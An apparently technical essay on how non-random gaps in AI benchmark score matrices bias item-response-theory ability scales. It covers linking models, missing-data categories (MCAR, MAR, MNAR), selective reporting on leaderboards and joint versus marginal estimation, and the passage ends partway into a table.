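# Non-random missing scores when AI models and benchmarks are placed on one scale

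## Score matrices, ability scales and the kinds of missing data

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and independent evaluators run AI models on benchmarks. To compare many models, analysts collect the results in a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, where each cell holds a score or is empty. They can then estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a common scale, even for models that were never run on the same benchmark. Forecasters extrapolate the trend in these ability estimates over time.

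Most cells in a score matrix are usually empty, and largely not by chance. Evaluators run hard new benchmarks mainly on recent, strong models, while scores on old benchmarks come mainly from older models. How much this harms the estimates depends on why the cells are empty, and the statistics of missing data classifies the possible reasons.

Even the filled cells in a column of the matrix are comparable only to the extent that their scores were produced under similar conditions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, points out that a score depends on the model, benchmark version, prompting method, computing budget, scorer and date, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

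### Why one benchmark is not enough

As models improve, their scores on any single benchmark eventually approach a ceiling near 100%, where the scores hardly separate one model from another. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models can't be reliably told apart and their scores are close to the highest any model has reached. They compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the statistical error of that gap, and found 29 of 60 text benchmarks highly or very highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but the difference was not statistically significant. The count depends heavily on how much a larger test set is assumed to reduce the error. When the team moved that assumption to either extreme, only about a fifth of the benchmarks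 stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years.

Scores near the floor of 0% also fail to show differences in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, although the second was far more capable than the first.

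This is a serious limit for forecasting. The usual method, as Costa describes it, is to choose an indicator, estimate its rate of change and solve for the date at which it crosses a threshold. A benchmark that is informative for two years gives a rate based on only those two years, and its scores cannot rise past 100%. A scale that joins many benchmarks of different difficulty can remain informative for much longer. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They extrapolated from 2.65 for GPT-5 to about 4.4 in October 2028. They also tested the forecast that a line drawn in September 2024 would have given. It slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then.

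People who worry about one dangerous capability want the same kind of scale for that capability. To judge whether Anthropic's model Mythos Preview was a jump in offensive cyber ability, Epoch AI made a cyber version of its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the result can show a one-off jump in cyber ability but not how fast that ability grows over the years. Forecasting when AI will reach a cyber threshold requires a scale that covers a long period and takes its pace from the cyber scores themselves.

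### The item response formula

The tool for building such scales comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory assumes that a score depends on the ability of whoever takes the test and on two properties of the test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, its position on the common scale. The difficulty b is the ability at which the expected score is 50%. The slope a, often called discrimination, determines how fast the expected score rises with ability near the difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%.

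The logit, ln(p/(1−p)), straightens the curve by mapping a score p between 0 and 1 to an unbounded scale. The logit of the expected score is a(θ − b). With a slope of 1, an expected score of 50% means that ability equals difficulty, 88.1% means the model is two units above the benchmark, and 98.2% means it is four units above. The first two units above the difficulty raise the expected score by 38 percentage points, while the step from four units to six raises it by 1.6 points, which in practice cannot be distinguished from noise.

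Slopes differ considerably between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty on the ECI scale but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply, but over a narrower range.

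Analysts can fit the formula to single questions or to whole-benchmark averages. With single questions, each answer counts as 1 or 0 and the formula gives the probability of a 1. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) does this for eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 questions in all. It estimates a difficulty and a slope for every question, using answers collected for the paper from up to 192 language models. Ho and colleagues instead used one average score per model and benchmark, 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, because models' answers to individual questions have not been published for many benchmarks. In that version, the slope reflects how widely question difficulty varies within a benchmark.

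Using average scores brings in many more benchmarks, but if somebody splits a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit gives its content double weight without any new information. The curve runs from 0% to 100%, although guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test and faulty questions can hold the ceiling below 100%. The fit also uses a single number to represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several fell short on GeoBench, which involves images.

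### Origin and unit of the scale

The formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Expected scores therefore stay the same if 100 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all abilities and difficulties are doubled and all slopes are halved. Because the scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, the analyst has to choose both. Without a fixed choice, it would be hard to compare two fits, such as those from before and after a batch of new results.

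Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the current ECI, Epoch AI instead makes all difficulties sum to zero and all slopes multiply to one during the fit, then rescales and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. Because these two values are fixed, they have no error bars, and the interval around any other model's value shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. Only differences between ECI values are meaningful. Epoch AI notes that even with the origin and unit fixed, a model's value can shift slightly when new results for other models are added, because the fit uses all the data jointly.

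### Three models and two benchmarks

In this example, three models called Old, Middle and New have abilities 0, 2 and 4, and two benchmarks called Easy and Hard have difficulties 0 and 4. All slopes are 1, and for simplicity every score equals its expected value. Evaluators ran Old only on Easy, New only on Hard, and Middle on both.

| | Easy (b = 0) | Hard (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Old (θ = 0) | 50% | not run (would be 1.8%) |
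| Middle (θ = 2) | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| New (θ = 4) | not run (would be 98.2%) | 50% |
| Average of observed scores | 69% | 31% |
| Average of the full table | 78.8% | 21.2% |

The benchmarks' observed averages differ by 38 points, but in the full table the gap is more than 57 points. The observed gap is smaller because the Easy column is missing its best score and the Hard column is missing its worst.

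The row averages are even more misleading. All three models have an observed average of exactly 50%, so a leaderboard of averages would show no progress from Old to New. If every cell were filled, the averages would be 25.9%, 50% and 74.1%.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this failure. In one simulation, eight invented security products faced six types of attack, but a third of the product-attack pairs were left untested, and the weak products were tested mostly on easy attacks. Ranking by plain averages gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order (1 would be perfect agreement), while ranking by a fitted item response model gave 1.00. The test favored the model because Kang generated the data from the same formula the model assumes, but it does confirm that the model can correct for unequal difficulty when that formula holds.

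If the analyst knows the slopes, the correction in the small example can be worked out by hand. The difficulty of Easy is set to 0. Old scored 50% on Easy, so its ability is also 0. Middle scored 88.1% on Easy, a logit of 2, so its ability is 2. Middle scored 11.9% on Hard, a logit of −2, so Hard's difficulty is 4. New scored 50% on Hard, so its ability is also 4. Old and New are therefore four units apart, although they share no benchmark, and the analyst can calculate the two missing scores.

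Middle was the only link between the old and new ends of the scale. Without it, Old is still level with Easy and New with Hard, but the distance between the two pairs could be zero, four or forty units. Any of these distances fits the remaining scores perfectly.

A model tested on both old and new benchmarks, as Middle was, is a linking model. A linking benchmark, run on both old and new models, serves the same purpose. Educational testers have long linked test forms through people who took several of them. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies the idea to language models, in a setting where every model answered every question and more than 3,000 models helped calibrate each benchmark. With so many links, an odd result from one model has little effect. When Middle is the only link, however, a score of 6.9% on Hard instead of 11.9% would have raised the estimate for New from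 4 to 4.6. That estimate is even less certain if the analyst also has to estimate the slope of Hard, because a slope of 0.5 with both Hard and New at 6 reproduces the four scores just as well.

### The observation mask and why cells are empty

The observation mask R is a table with a one for each score the analyst has and a zero for each missing score. In the example, its rows are (1, 0) for Old, (1, 1) for Middle and (0, 1) for New. Statisticians classify the processes that produce the zeros by how they relate to the scores.

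This classification grew out of *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), a paper on when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data. Statisticians call missingness ignorable if leaving it out of the model does not bias the estimates. Some of the labels now in use came later. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin defined "missing at random" and "observed at random", and that what people now call "missing completely at random" combines the two for the pattern of missing values that actually occurred.

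Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the mask is unrelated to any score, observed or not. Suppose an evaluator ran all six combinations of model and benchmark, and a disk failure then wiped out two results at random. Old on Hard and New on Easy would be one of fifteen equally likely pairs to lose.

Scores are missing at random (MAR) when, given what was observed, the mask does not depend on the unobserved scores. Despite the name, the mask may depend heavily on observed scores. For example, an evaluator with a small budget might toss a coin to decide whether each model starts on Easy or Hard. A model that starts on Easy also takes Hard if it scores above 80%, and a model that starts on Hard also takes Easy if it scores below 20%. Old starts on Easy, gets 50% and stops. New starts on Hard, gets 50% and stops. Middle takes both, whichever comes first. The two missing scores,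 Old on Hard and New on Easy, are MAR because only coin tosses and observed scores determined which runs were skipped.

Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) when the mask depends on unobserved scores even after accounting for the observed ones. This would happen if the developer of Old ran it on Hard, saw 1.8% and left the number out of its report because it was low. Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the evaluations they report, and it tries to limit the effect with its own runs and with independent leaderboards, which give results regardless of outcome. Good results can also be MNAR, as when a laboratory skips Easy for New because its private trial runs came out near 100%.

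The exact definitions compare complete tables, which include the scores in unobserved cells. Under MAR, the mask R has the same probability for any two complete tables that agree in every observed cell. MCAR is stricter, because the probability must be the same for any two complete tables. The withheld result violates MAR. The developer hides Old's true score of 1.8% on Hard but would have published a score of 30%, so the probability of the mask differs between two tables that differ only in an empty cell.

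Seaman and colleagues found that authors use "missing at random" (MAR) in two senses. Rubin's definition concerns only the mask that occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every mask that could have occurred. Suppose a developer withholds any score below 5%, but all its scores were higher, so it published everything. The data are MAR in Rubin's sense, since no score is missing, but not in the stricter sense, because the developer would have withheld a low score. In both senses, MAR is an assumption within the analyst's model of the mask, and the real process may be different.

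The disk failure, the thrifty evaluator, the developer who withheld a result and the laboratory that skipped Easy all produce the same four scores and the same mask. An analyst cannot tell from the table alone which case occurred, and has to find out who ran which evaluations and why.

Which scores are missing often depends on the models' release dates. Suppose evaluators choose benchmarks only by a model's age, so that models from before some year take Easy, later models take Hard, and a few from around that year take both. Once the analyst accounts for release dates, the pattern of missing scores gives no further information about their values. Some statisticians call this covariate-dependent MCAR. If the analysis leaves out the dates, an empty cell under Hard suggests that the model is old and probably weak.

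## Mapping which scores are missing and establishing why

The first step with a real score matrix is to find out which scores are missing and then why, because two tables with the same share of empty cells can be misleading to very different degrees. Kang simulated ten systems and ten tests over a grid of 150 conditions, deleting scores either at random or according to the difficulty of the tests. When at least 40% of the cells were empty, ranking the systems by plain averages gave a mean ranking error of 0.057 if the gaps were random and 0.118 if they followed difficulty, so about half of the error in the second case came from where the gaps were.

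### Two published matrices

Ho and colleagues used a matrix of 179 models and 38 benchmarks that is about 19% full. The average model has seven scores, and the average benchmark has 35.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a larger and emptier table to predict missing scores from known ones. They started with a few recent releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, read the developers' reports, added every model those reports mentioned, and searched a fixed list of leaderboards. This gave 188 models, 316 benchmarks and 4,493 scores, which fill 7.6% of the cells. They merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. Removing a model can push a benchmark below its minimum, so they repeated the filter until it removed nothing more.

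| Minimum scores per model / per benchmark | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| 15 / 8 (the version they used) | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| 15 / 12 | 61 | 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% |
| 15 / 16 | 53 | 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% |
| 20 / 12 | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |

The fill rate thus depends heavily on the filter. The densest version is nearly half full but omits 70% of the raw scores. Even in the 84-by-133 table, blocks without gaps are small: 42 models have scores on the same four benchmarks, 11 on the same seven, and only 6 on the same thirteen.

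Coverage in this matrix also varies with release date, because developers often report scores for newer models on different benchmarks than for older ones. The way the matrix grew probably adds to this, since an old model that no leaderboard covers could enter only if a newer model's report included it for comparison.

### Drawing the mask

Sorting the rows by model release date and the columns by benchmark release date makes such patterns visible in a plot of the observation mask, with a dark square for every score. If evaluators mostly run current models on current benchmarks, the dark squares form a diagonal band with two empty corners, one for old models on new benchmarks and the other for new models on old benchmarks. Calculating separate fill rates for cells where the benchmark is older than the model and cells where it is newer also helps, since someone has to go back to an old model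 to fill the cells with newer benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the rows and columns of their score table by coverage. This shows how much of the table is nearly empty, but it moves the gaps towards one corner whatever their cause, so it cannot replace the plot sorted by date.

It also helps to color the squares by the source of each score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then covered 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from external leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. All of those 14 except Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, came out in 2022 or earlier. The easy end of the scale therefore depends largely on scores that developers chose to publish.

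### Counting shared models and checking the links

The drawing shows where scores are sparse, but the fit depends on overlap, which is the number of models that have scores on both benchmarks in a pair. The product of the transposed mask and the mask gives the counts for all pairs at once. When the benchmarks are in date order, low counts far from the diagonal mean that few models link the old benchmarks to the new.

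Benchmarks often have few models in common. To correlate benchmarks with one another, Epoch AI kept only a set in which every pair shared at least five models, which left 15 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had the same problem when they compared their benchmarks with measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI models can complete. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data.

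A plain count of shared models can also make the benchmarks in the table look better linked than they are. A shared model that scored 0% on the harder benchmark shows only that the benchmark is well above the model's ability, so it's worth making a second count of only the scores between about 10% and 90%. The spread of ability among the shared models matters too, because five models of nearly equal ability can show that one benchmark is harder than another but show almost nothing about either benchmark's slope.

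The next step is to check whether the scores connect all the models and benchmarks in the table. Each score links one model to one benchmark. Starting from any model, the analyst marks the benchmarks on which it has a score, then the models with a score on any of those benchmarks, and continues until there is nothing new to mark. If any models or benchmarks remain unmarked, the table consists of separate groups, and the scores contain no information about how far apart those groups are on the scale.

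The fitting program may not warn that the table is divided. Ho and colleagues' method includes a small penalty on large parameter values. If the table were divided, the penalty would still produce a distance between the pieces, but that distance would come from the penalty alone. Other programs fail to return estimates, as the item response package mirt did for tables with complex patterns of gaps in simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026).

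Being connected is a minimum requirement. The table of Old, Middle and New is connected, but if the slopes are free, it has only four scores for five unknowns, even after the analyst fixes the origin and unit. Ho and colleagues' fit has 1,324 scores for 253 free parameters, or about five per parameter. That average doesn't show how the scores are distributed, and a recent benchmark with four scores close to zero is still poorly determined.

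Deleting each model and each benchmark in turn and repeating the check shows which ones keep the table connected. In the example, removing Middle splits the table. A large table will rarely split after a single deletion, so it is more useful to count the models with informative scores on benchmarks from both before and after a chosen date, such as the end of 2023. If there are only three, the distance between the older and newer parts of the scale depends on those three models, and any oddity in their scores affects the trend.

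Ho and colleagues ran a related test 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on the typical benchmark. But random deletion can leave the few important links in place, so an analyst should also remove those deliberately and refit.

### Regressing the mask on what is known

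Sorting and counting show that the gaps follow release dates. A regression shows whether anything else is going on. Each cell of the table becomes one observation, whose outcome is 1 if the score exists and 0 if it doesn't:

logit(probability that the score exists) = c₀ + c₁·(date gap) + c₂·(developer) + c₃·(cost) + c₄·(predicted score)

The date gap is the benchmark's release date minus the model's. It should have separate coefficients for positive and negative values, because the two empty corners have different causes. The developer term is a set of terms, one for each company. Cost belongs in the equation because evaluators can't run everything. Some evaluations cost thousands of dollars and take several days, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos. The predicted score comes from a first fit of the ability scale. A squared term for its distance from 50% is also useful, since evaluators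 may avoid both hopeless and trivial runs.

The prediction for a filled cell has to come from a fit that excludes that cell's score. Otherwise, filled cells get better predictions than empty ones just because the fit used their scores. The cells within a row are also far from independent, because a developer often publishes a dozen scores in a single report. Error bars should therefore be calculated with each model, or each report, as one unit.

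If c₄ is clearly positive even with the dates included, evaluators are more likely to run or publish evaluations on which they can expect a good result. This rules out MCAR. The scores could still be MAR, because the prediction is a function of observed scores. If c₄ is near zero, the dates and the other terms may explain the mask, but a developer who hides only surprisingly bad results would barely affect this coefficient.

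A second check is to compare developers' own figures with the predictions, and to do the same for independent runs of similar models and benchmarks. If developers' figures exceed their predictions more often than the independent figures do, selective reporting could explain it, but so could better prompting or larger computing budgets.

### Causes of an empty cell

The pattern that the regression describes can have several causes, which bias a fit differently. The last column of this table compares the unseen score with what a fit accounting for release dates would predict.

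| Why the cell is empty | What the gap depended on | Unseen score compared with its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark came out after the model, and nobody went back | Release dates | About the same |
| The provider withdrew the model before anyone ran the benchmark | The model's age and the provider's policy | About the same |
| Evaluators dropped a saturated benchmark | Other models' published scores | About the same, near the ceiling |
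| Evaluators skipped a run because they expected a score near zero | The model's published scores, or a private trial run | About the same if they used published scores, probably lower if they used a trial |
| The developer saw a poor score and withheld it | The score itself | Lower |
| The analyst filtered the score out | The filter's rule | Known, because the score exists |

When missing scores are lower than predicted, a fit that ignores the gaps overestimates the model's ability and underestimates the benchmark's difficulty. Assuming that missing scores are about the same as their predictions also means assuming that the curve holds where there is no data. For example, the prediction of 1.8% for Old on Hard depends on the formula holding four units away from the nearest evidence.

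Withdrawn models leave gaps even in well-planned studies. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) set out to run 18 leading models on about 61,500 test questions each. Of the 1,106,964 model-question pairs, 47,521 (4.3%) had no score, partly because some model versions were no longer available.

Removals are much more common on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had silently stopped testing 205 of 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47 entries. Of the silently removed models, 64% had openly available weights. Arena ratings also come from a fitted scale that links models through shared opponents, so these removals weaken the links. Researchers can still run a removed open model on later benchmarks because its weights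 remain available for download, but they can't run a closed model once its provider shuts it off.

Scores on single questions can also be missing because a model refuses to answer and the evaluator records nothing. This matters most for dangerous capabilities. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* lists safety refusals as an example of MCAR and questions that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of MNAR. MNAR seems the safer label for a cyber or biology benchmark, because refusals probably cluster on the most dangerous questions, which may well be the hardest.

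### What filters remove

The analyst's own filters are the easiest cause of missing scores to examine, because the discarded scores still exist. The Epoch Capabilities Index includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Epoch AI first rescales each benchmark so that 0 is the score expected from random guessing and 1 is the highest score possible given the known faulty questions. On a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score counts towards the four if it lies between 32.5% and 92.5%. The earlier rule, which Ho and colleagues also used, required only four scores of any size.

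The stricter rule ensures that every model has some scores away from the floor and ceiling. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0 and 1. This is sensible because deleting individual extreme scores would make the mask depend directly on the scores themselves.

The rule can exclude models at both ends of the scale. A weak old model whose new scores are all close to zero drops out, even if it could have served as a link. A very strong model can't be included until there are benchmarks that are hard enough. There may also be a small bias at the threshold, since a weak model with a true level of 0.09 on some benchmark has its score counted only when chance lifts it above 0.1. Anyone with the raw scores can check the effect of relaxing the rule. When Ho and colleagues varied their own minimum, the estimated abilities stayed similar, but looser versions produced more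 outliers.

Excluding early models made a larger difference. Ho and colleagues' main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards because few earlier models have enough scores. Including about 100 earlier scores lowers the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower before 2023, so the change does not prove bias, but any forecast that extrapolates the higher rate depends on this choice of start date.

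Keeping only the best result also filters the scores. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance from runs with different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI keeps the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. A model tested in eight settings has more chances of a lucky result than a model tested once, and recent reasoning models tend to have more settings.

In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) started with 152 models and 51 benchmarks for spatial reasoning and robotics, where companies choose their own benchmarks and the choices barely overlap. They kept 12 benchmarks and the 51 models that already had scores on at least 8 of them, then ran 159 of the missing evaluations themselves. The finished table contains 564 of 612 possible scores, or 92%. The models are still a selected group, because each was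 included only if others had already reported most of its 12 scores.

### Selective reporting

The most troublesome gaps in the table arise when developers withhold poor scores, and the evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of it by dividing benchmarks into reported and unreported sets, according to whether any of eight large developers had ever published a score on them. They then estimated the models' abilities separately from each set. They used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, nine reported and ten unreported, to keep the sets similar in difficulty. To link the two scales, they included one shared benchmark in both fits, and they repeated the analysis with each benchmark in that role.

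Ho and colleagues found that abilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the reported set, equivalent to two to three months of progress. To test whether this could be chance, they divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each linking benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so random divisions quite often gave a difference as large as the real one. They concluded that there was no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting or of training towards particular benchmarks.

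With only 19 benchmarks, the test could have missed anything but a large effect. Its labels applied to whole benchmarks, although developers withhold individual scores. A single published score was enough to count a benchmark as reported, even if most of its other scores came from independent runs that nobody had selected. Restricting the comparison to recent benchmarks also excluded nearly all of those for which the index now relies on developers' reports.

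Another weakness of the test is that it can detect only an advantage that some models have and others lack. Suppose selective reporting or special training raises every model's score on a reported benchmark by the equivalent of 0.3 ability units. Placing the benchmark 0.3 units lower on the scale fits the higher scores equally well, so the estimated abilities don't change and the test finds nothing.

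Singh and colleagues found more direct evidence in data covering two million Chatbot Arena votes. The site let some developers test several unreleased variants of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. They disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

Choosing the best of several noisy results biases the score upward even when all the variants are equally good. If ten variants have ratings with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points above the true value on average. The table then includes that inflated score but not the other nine, which would have corrected it.

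LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the claim that the same model can receive substantially different scores. LMArena attributes the difference between the two ratings, 1069 and 1054, to ordinary statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is a fair reply to the claim, but it doesn't answer the charge of selection, because a developer that keeps the higher of two results benefits from noise of this size. LMArena also says that any developer may submit as many variants as it likes, within the site's capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more. Even with equal access, the developers that submit the most variants would have the most biased scores.

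LMArena's better argument, as The Decoder reported it, is that testing before release helps developers find the variant that people prefer. If the developer then releases that variant, its real advantage is not bias. But the developer may release a different one, as Meta did with Llama 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that the Llama 4 Maverick on its site had been customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. That version's score belonged in a separate row of the table from the model that the public could download.

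Arena's rules now address part of the problem. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. If they release one, its score counts as preliminary until it has enough new votes, which should gradually remove the part of the score due to luck. Once testing of a public model has begun, no one can stop it, and Arena publishes the result.

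It is uncertain how far this applies to other benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index excludes Arena-type ratings, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix includes them. In that matrix, about four in five scores come from material that model developers published, yet about half come from a source other than the model's developer. If both figures are right, many of the scores must be ones that a developer published for a rival's model. Developers have the opposite incentive when reporting those scores, since they gain by showing competitors at their weakest.

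### Why the table cannot separate MAR from MNAR

No test on the score matrix can reveal whether developers withheld poor scores. Suppose, for example, that 100 models could have a score on a benchmark. Sixty scores are public, 45 of them above 30% and 15 below, and the other 40 cells are empty.

One explanation is that whether a score was published didn't depend on how good it was. The 40 missing scores would then split in the same proportion as the published ones, 30 good and 10 poor, for a total of 75 good scores and 25 poor ones. Another explanation is that developers published every good score and withheld 40 of their 55 poor ones, so only 45 of the 100 models scored above 30%. Both explanations, and any in between, predict the 45 good scores, 15 poor ones and 40 gaps that the analyst sees, so the data fit them all equally well.

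More information about the models doesn't remove the difficulty. An analyst can divide them by release date, developer and scores on other benchmarks, but within each group the same two explanations are available for the cells that remain empty. In general, the probability of a complete table and its mask is a product of two factors:

P(observed scores, mask) × P(unseen scores, given the observed scores and the mask)

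The data can only test the first factor. Keeping this factor from any MNAR model and replacing the second with a rule that predicts the unseen scores from the observed ones, without using the mask, gives a MAR model that fits the observed table equally well. The data can provide evidence against MCAR, for example when the mask follows release dates or published scores, but choosing between MAR and MNAR requires an assumption or evidence from outside the table.

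Outside evidence can help establish whether somebody decided to leave a cell empty before or after seeing the score. If an evaluator announces a fixed list of benchmarks in advance and publishes every result, a gap outside the list cannot be a withheld result. The same holds for models that a leaderboard has started to test, if it doesn't let developers stop a test. When a developer's report leaves out a benchmark that the company reported for its previous model, there is reason to ask whether a poor score was withheld. The benchmark may just have been saturated, and an independent run of the missing evaluation would show whether the score was poor.

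## Deciding whether a fitting method can ignore the gaps

Whether an analyst can leave the mask out of a fit depends on why the cells are empty and how the fitting method treats ability. The same two empty corners can bias one method but not another.

### The likelihood of the scores and the mask

Most fitting methods look for the parameter values that make the data most probable. The data include the mask as well as the scores, so the full likelihood is

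P(observed scores, R) = Σ P(all scores | θ, a, b) × P(R | all scores, θ, b, φ)

The sum runs over every value the unseen scores could have had. The symbol φ (phi) stands for the habits of evaluators and developers, such as how strongly they prefer recent models. Most programs maximise only the probability of the observed scores and do not use R.

*Item calibration in incomplete testing designs* (Eggen and Verhelst, 2011) applies Rubin's conditions for this shortcut to educational tests in which no student takes every question. The scores must be MAR, and φ must be distinct from the other parameters, meaning that any value of φ can occur with any values of the abilities and difficulties. These conditions guarantee that the shortcut gives the same maximum as the full likelihood, but not that the estimates approach the true values as the table grows.

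### Abilities as free parameters

Suppose evaluators choose their runs by how strong a model is and how hard a benchmark is, whatever score the run would produce. The probability of the mask then involves no unseen scores and can move outside the sum. What remains inside adds up to the ordinary score likelihood:

P(observed scores, R) = P(observed scores | θ, a, b) × P(R | θ, b, φ)

In joint estimation, each model's θ is a fixed unknown number, so the first factor describes the observed scores correctly whichever cells evaluators left empty. The second factor also contains some information about ability, because giving New only the Hard benchmark suggests that evaluators thought New was strong. Distinctness therefore fails, but the only consequence is that the fit doesn't use this information. Masks that depend on release dates or published scores also move outside the sum, so the fit can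 ignore them too.

This is why a joint fit of Old, Middle and New recovers the full four units despite the empty corners. The remaining problems are weak links between old and new benchmarks, and models with few scores.

When each model has few scores, a joint fit can misestimate the differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose thousands of models each answer the same two questions, both with a slope of 1, and the second question is one unit harder than the first. Models that get both right or both wrong give no information about the difference in difficulty. Among models with exactly one right answer, 73.1% got the easier question right, whatever their abilities. The joint fit places each of these models midway between the two difficulties, so the expected score on the easier question depends on only half the estimated gap. To reproduce 73.1%, that half must equal one unit, which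 makes the estimated gap two units, double the true value. Testing more models on the same two questions does not correct this.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, explain that this inconsistency is the main reason testing specialists came to prefer other methods. The unrestricted method also has no finite estimate for a test taker with every answer right or every answer wrong. They cap the size of all the parameters, which guarantees an estimate for everyone. They prove that the fitted probabilities approach the true ones, on average over the table, as the numbers of test takers and questions both grow. For a complete table with N test takers and J questions, their bound on the average squared error of the logits is proportional to √((N + J)/(NJ)), so making the table four times as long and four times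 as wide halves the bound.

The theory also allows many missing responses. But estimates can be accurate on average over the whole table and still be badly wrong in a small part of it, likely the newest benchmarks, which have few scores. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, derive valid confidence intervals for a class of models that includes this one, and apply them to language models. Their proofs assume that every cell has the same chance of being observed. A table ordered by date violates that assumption, so the intervals may not be valid there even if the estimates are reasonable.

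The doubling in the two-question example does not apply to benchmark averages, because a benchmark score usually summarises many questions and so measures a model's ability much more precisely than a single answer does. In the simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, adding questions while keeping the number of models fixed improved the ability estimates but generally did little for the question estimates. Adding models mainly improved the question estimates.

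For single questions with equal slopes, conditional estimation avoids the problem. In the example, it uses the 73.1% directly, and the logit of 73.1% is 1, which is the correct gap. This works because, once the number of right answers is known, knowing which answers were right adds no information about ability. Eggen and Verhelst stress that the method needs no assumption about how ability is distributed, and they cite earlier work showing that it loses very little information. When the analyst has to estimate the slopes, though, the number of right answers no longer contains all the information about ability, so the method can't be used for fits like the Epoch Capabilities Index.

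### Abilities drawn from one population

Marginal estimation deals with the shortage of scores per model by treating abilities as random draws from a population, usually a normal distribution. Instead of estimating every θ together with the difficulties, it averages over the abilities that each model might have:

P(observed scores) = product over models of ∫ P(the model's observed scores | θ, a, b) g(θ) dθ

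The method can estimate difficulties well from many models with a few scores each if the population distribution g is right.

Ability, θ, is now an unobserved random quantity, so Eggen and Verhelst count it as a missing value for every test taker. If evaluators give hard benchmarks to strong models, the mask depends on this missing value, and the data are no longer MAR. The gaps that joint estimation could ignore are now non-ignorable, even though the evaluators have behaved exactly as before.

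In the example without Middle, Old scored 50% on Easy and New scored 50% on Hard. The marginal fit assumes that both models come from one population centred on zero, so its best estimate of difficulty is zero for both benchmarks. It therefore treats Old and New as equally able. A joint fit would leave the distance between the Old-Easy pair and the New-Hard pair undetermined. The marginal fit returns a definite answer because assuming a common population is enough to make the difficulties estimable, even when the tests share no questions.

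Links reduce this bias but do not remove it. Eggen and Verhelst simulated 1,000 weaker students with a mean ability of −1 and 1,000 stronger ones with a mean of +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The weaker group took the first six of nine questions and the stronger group the last six, so they shared three.

| Question | Taken by | True difficulty | Estimate with one population | Estimate with two populations |
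|---|---|---|---|---|
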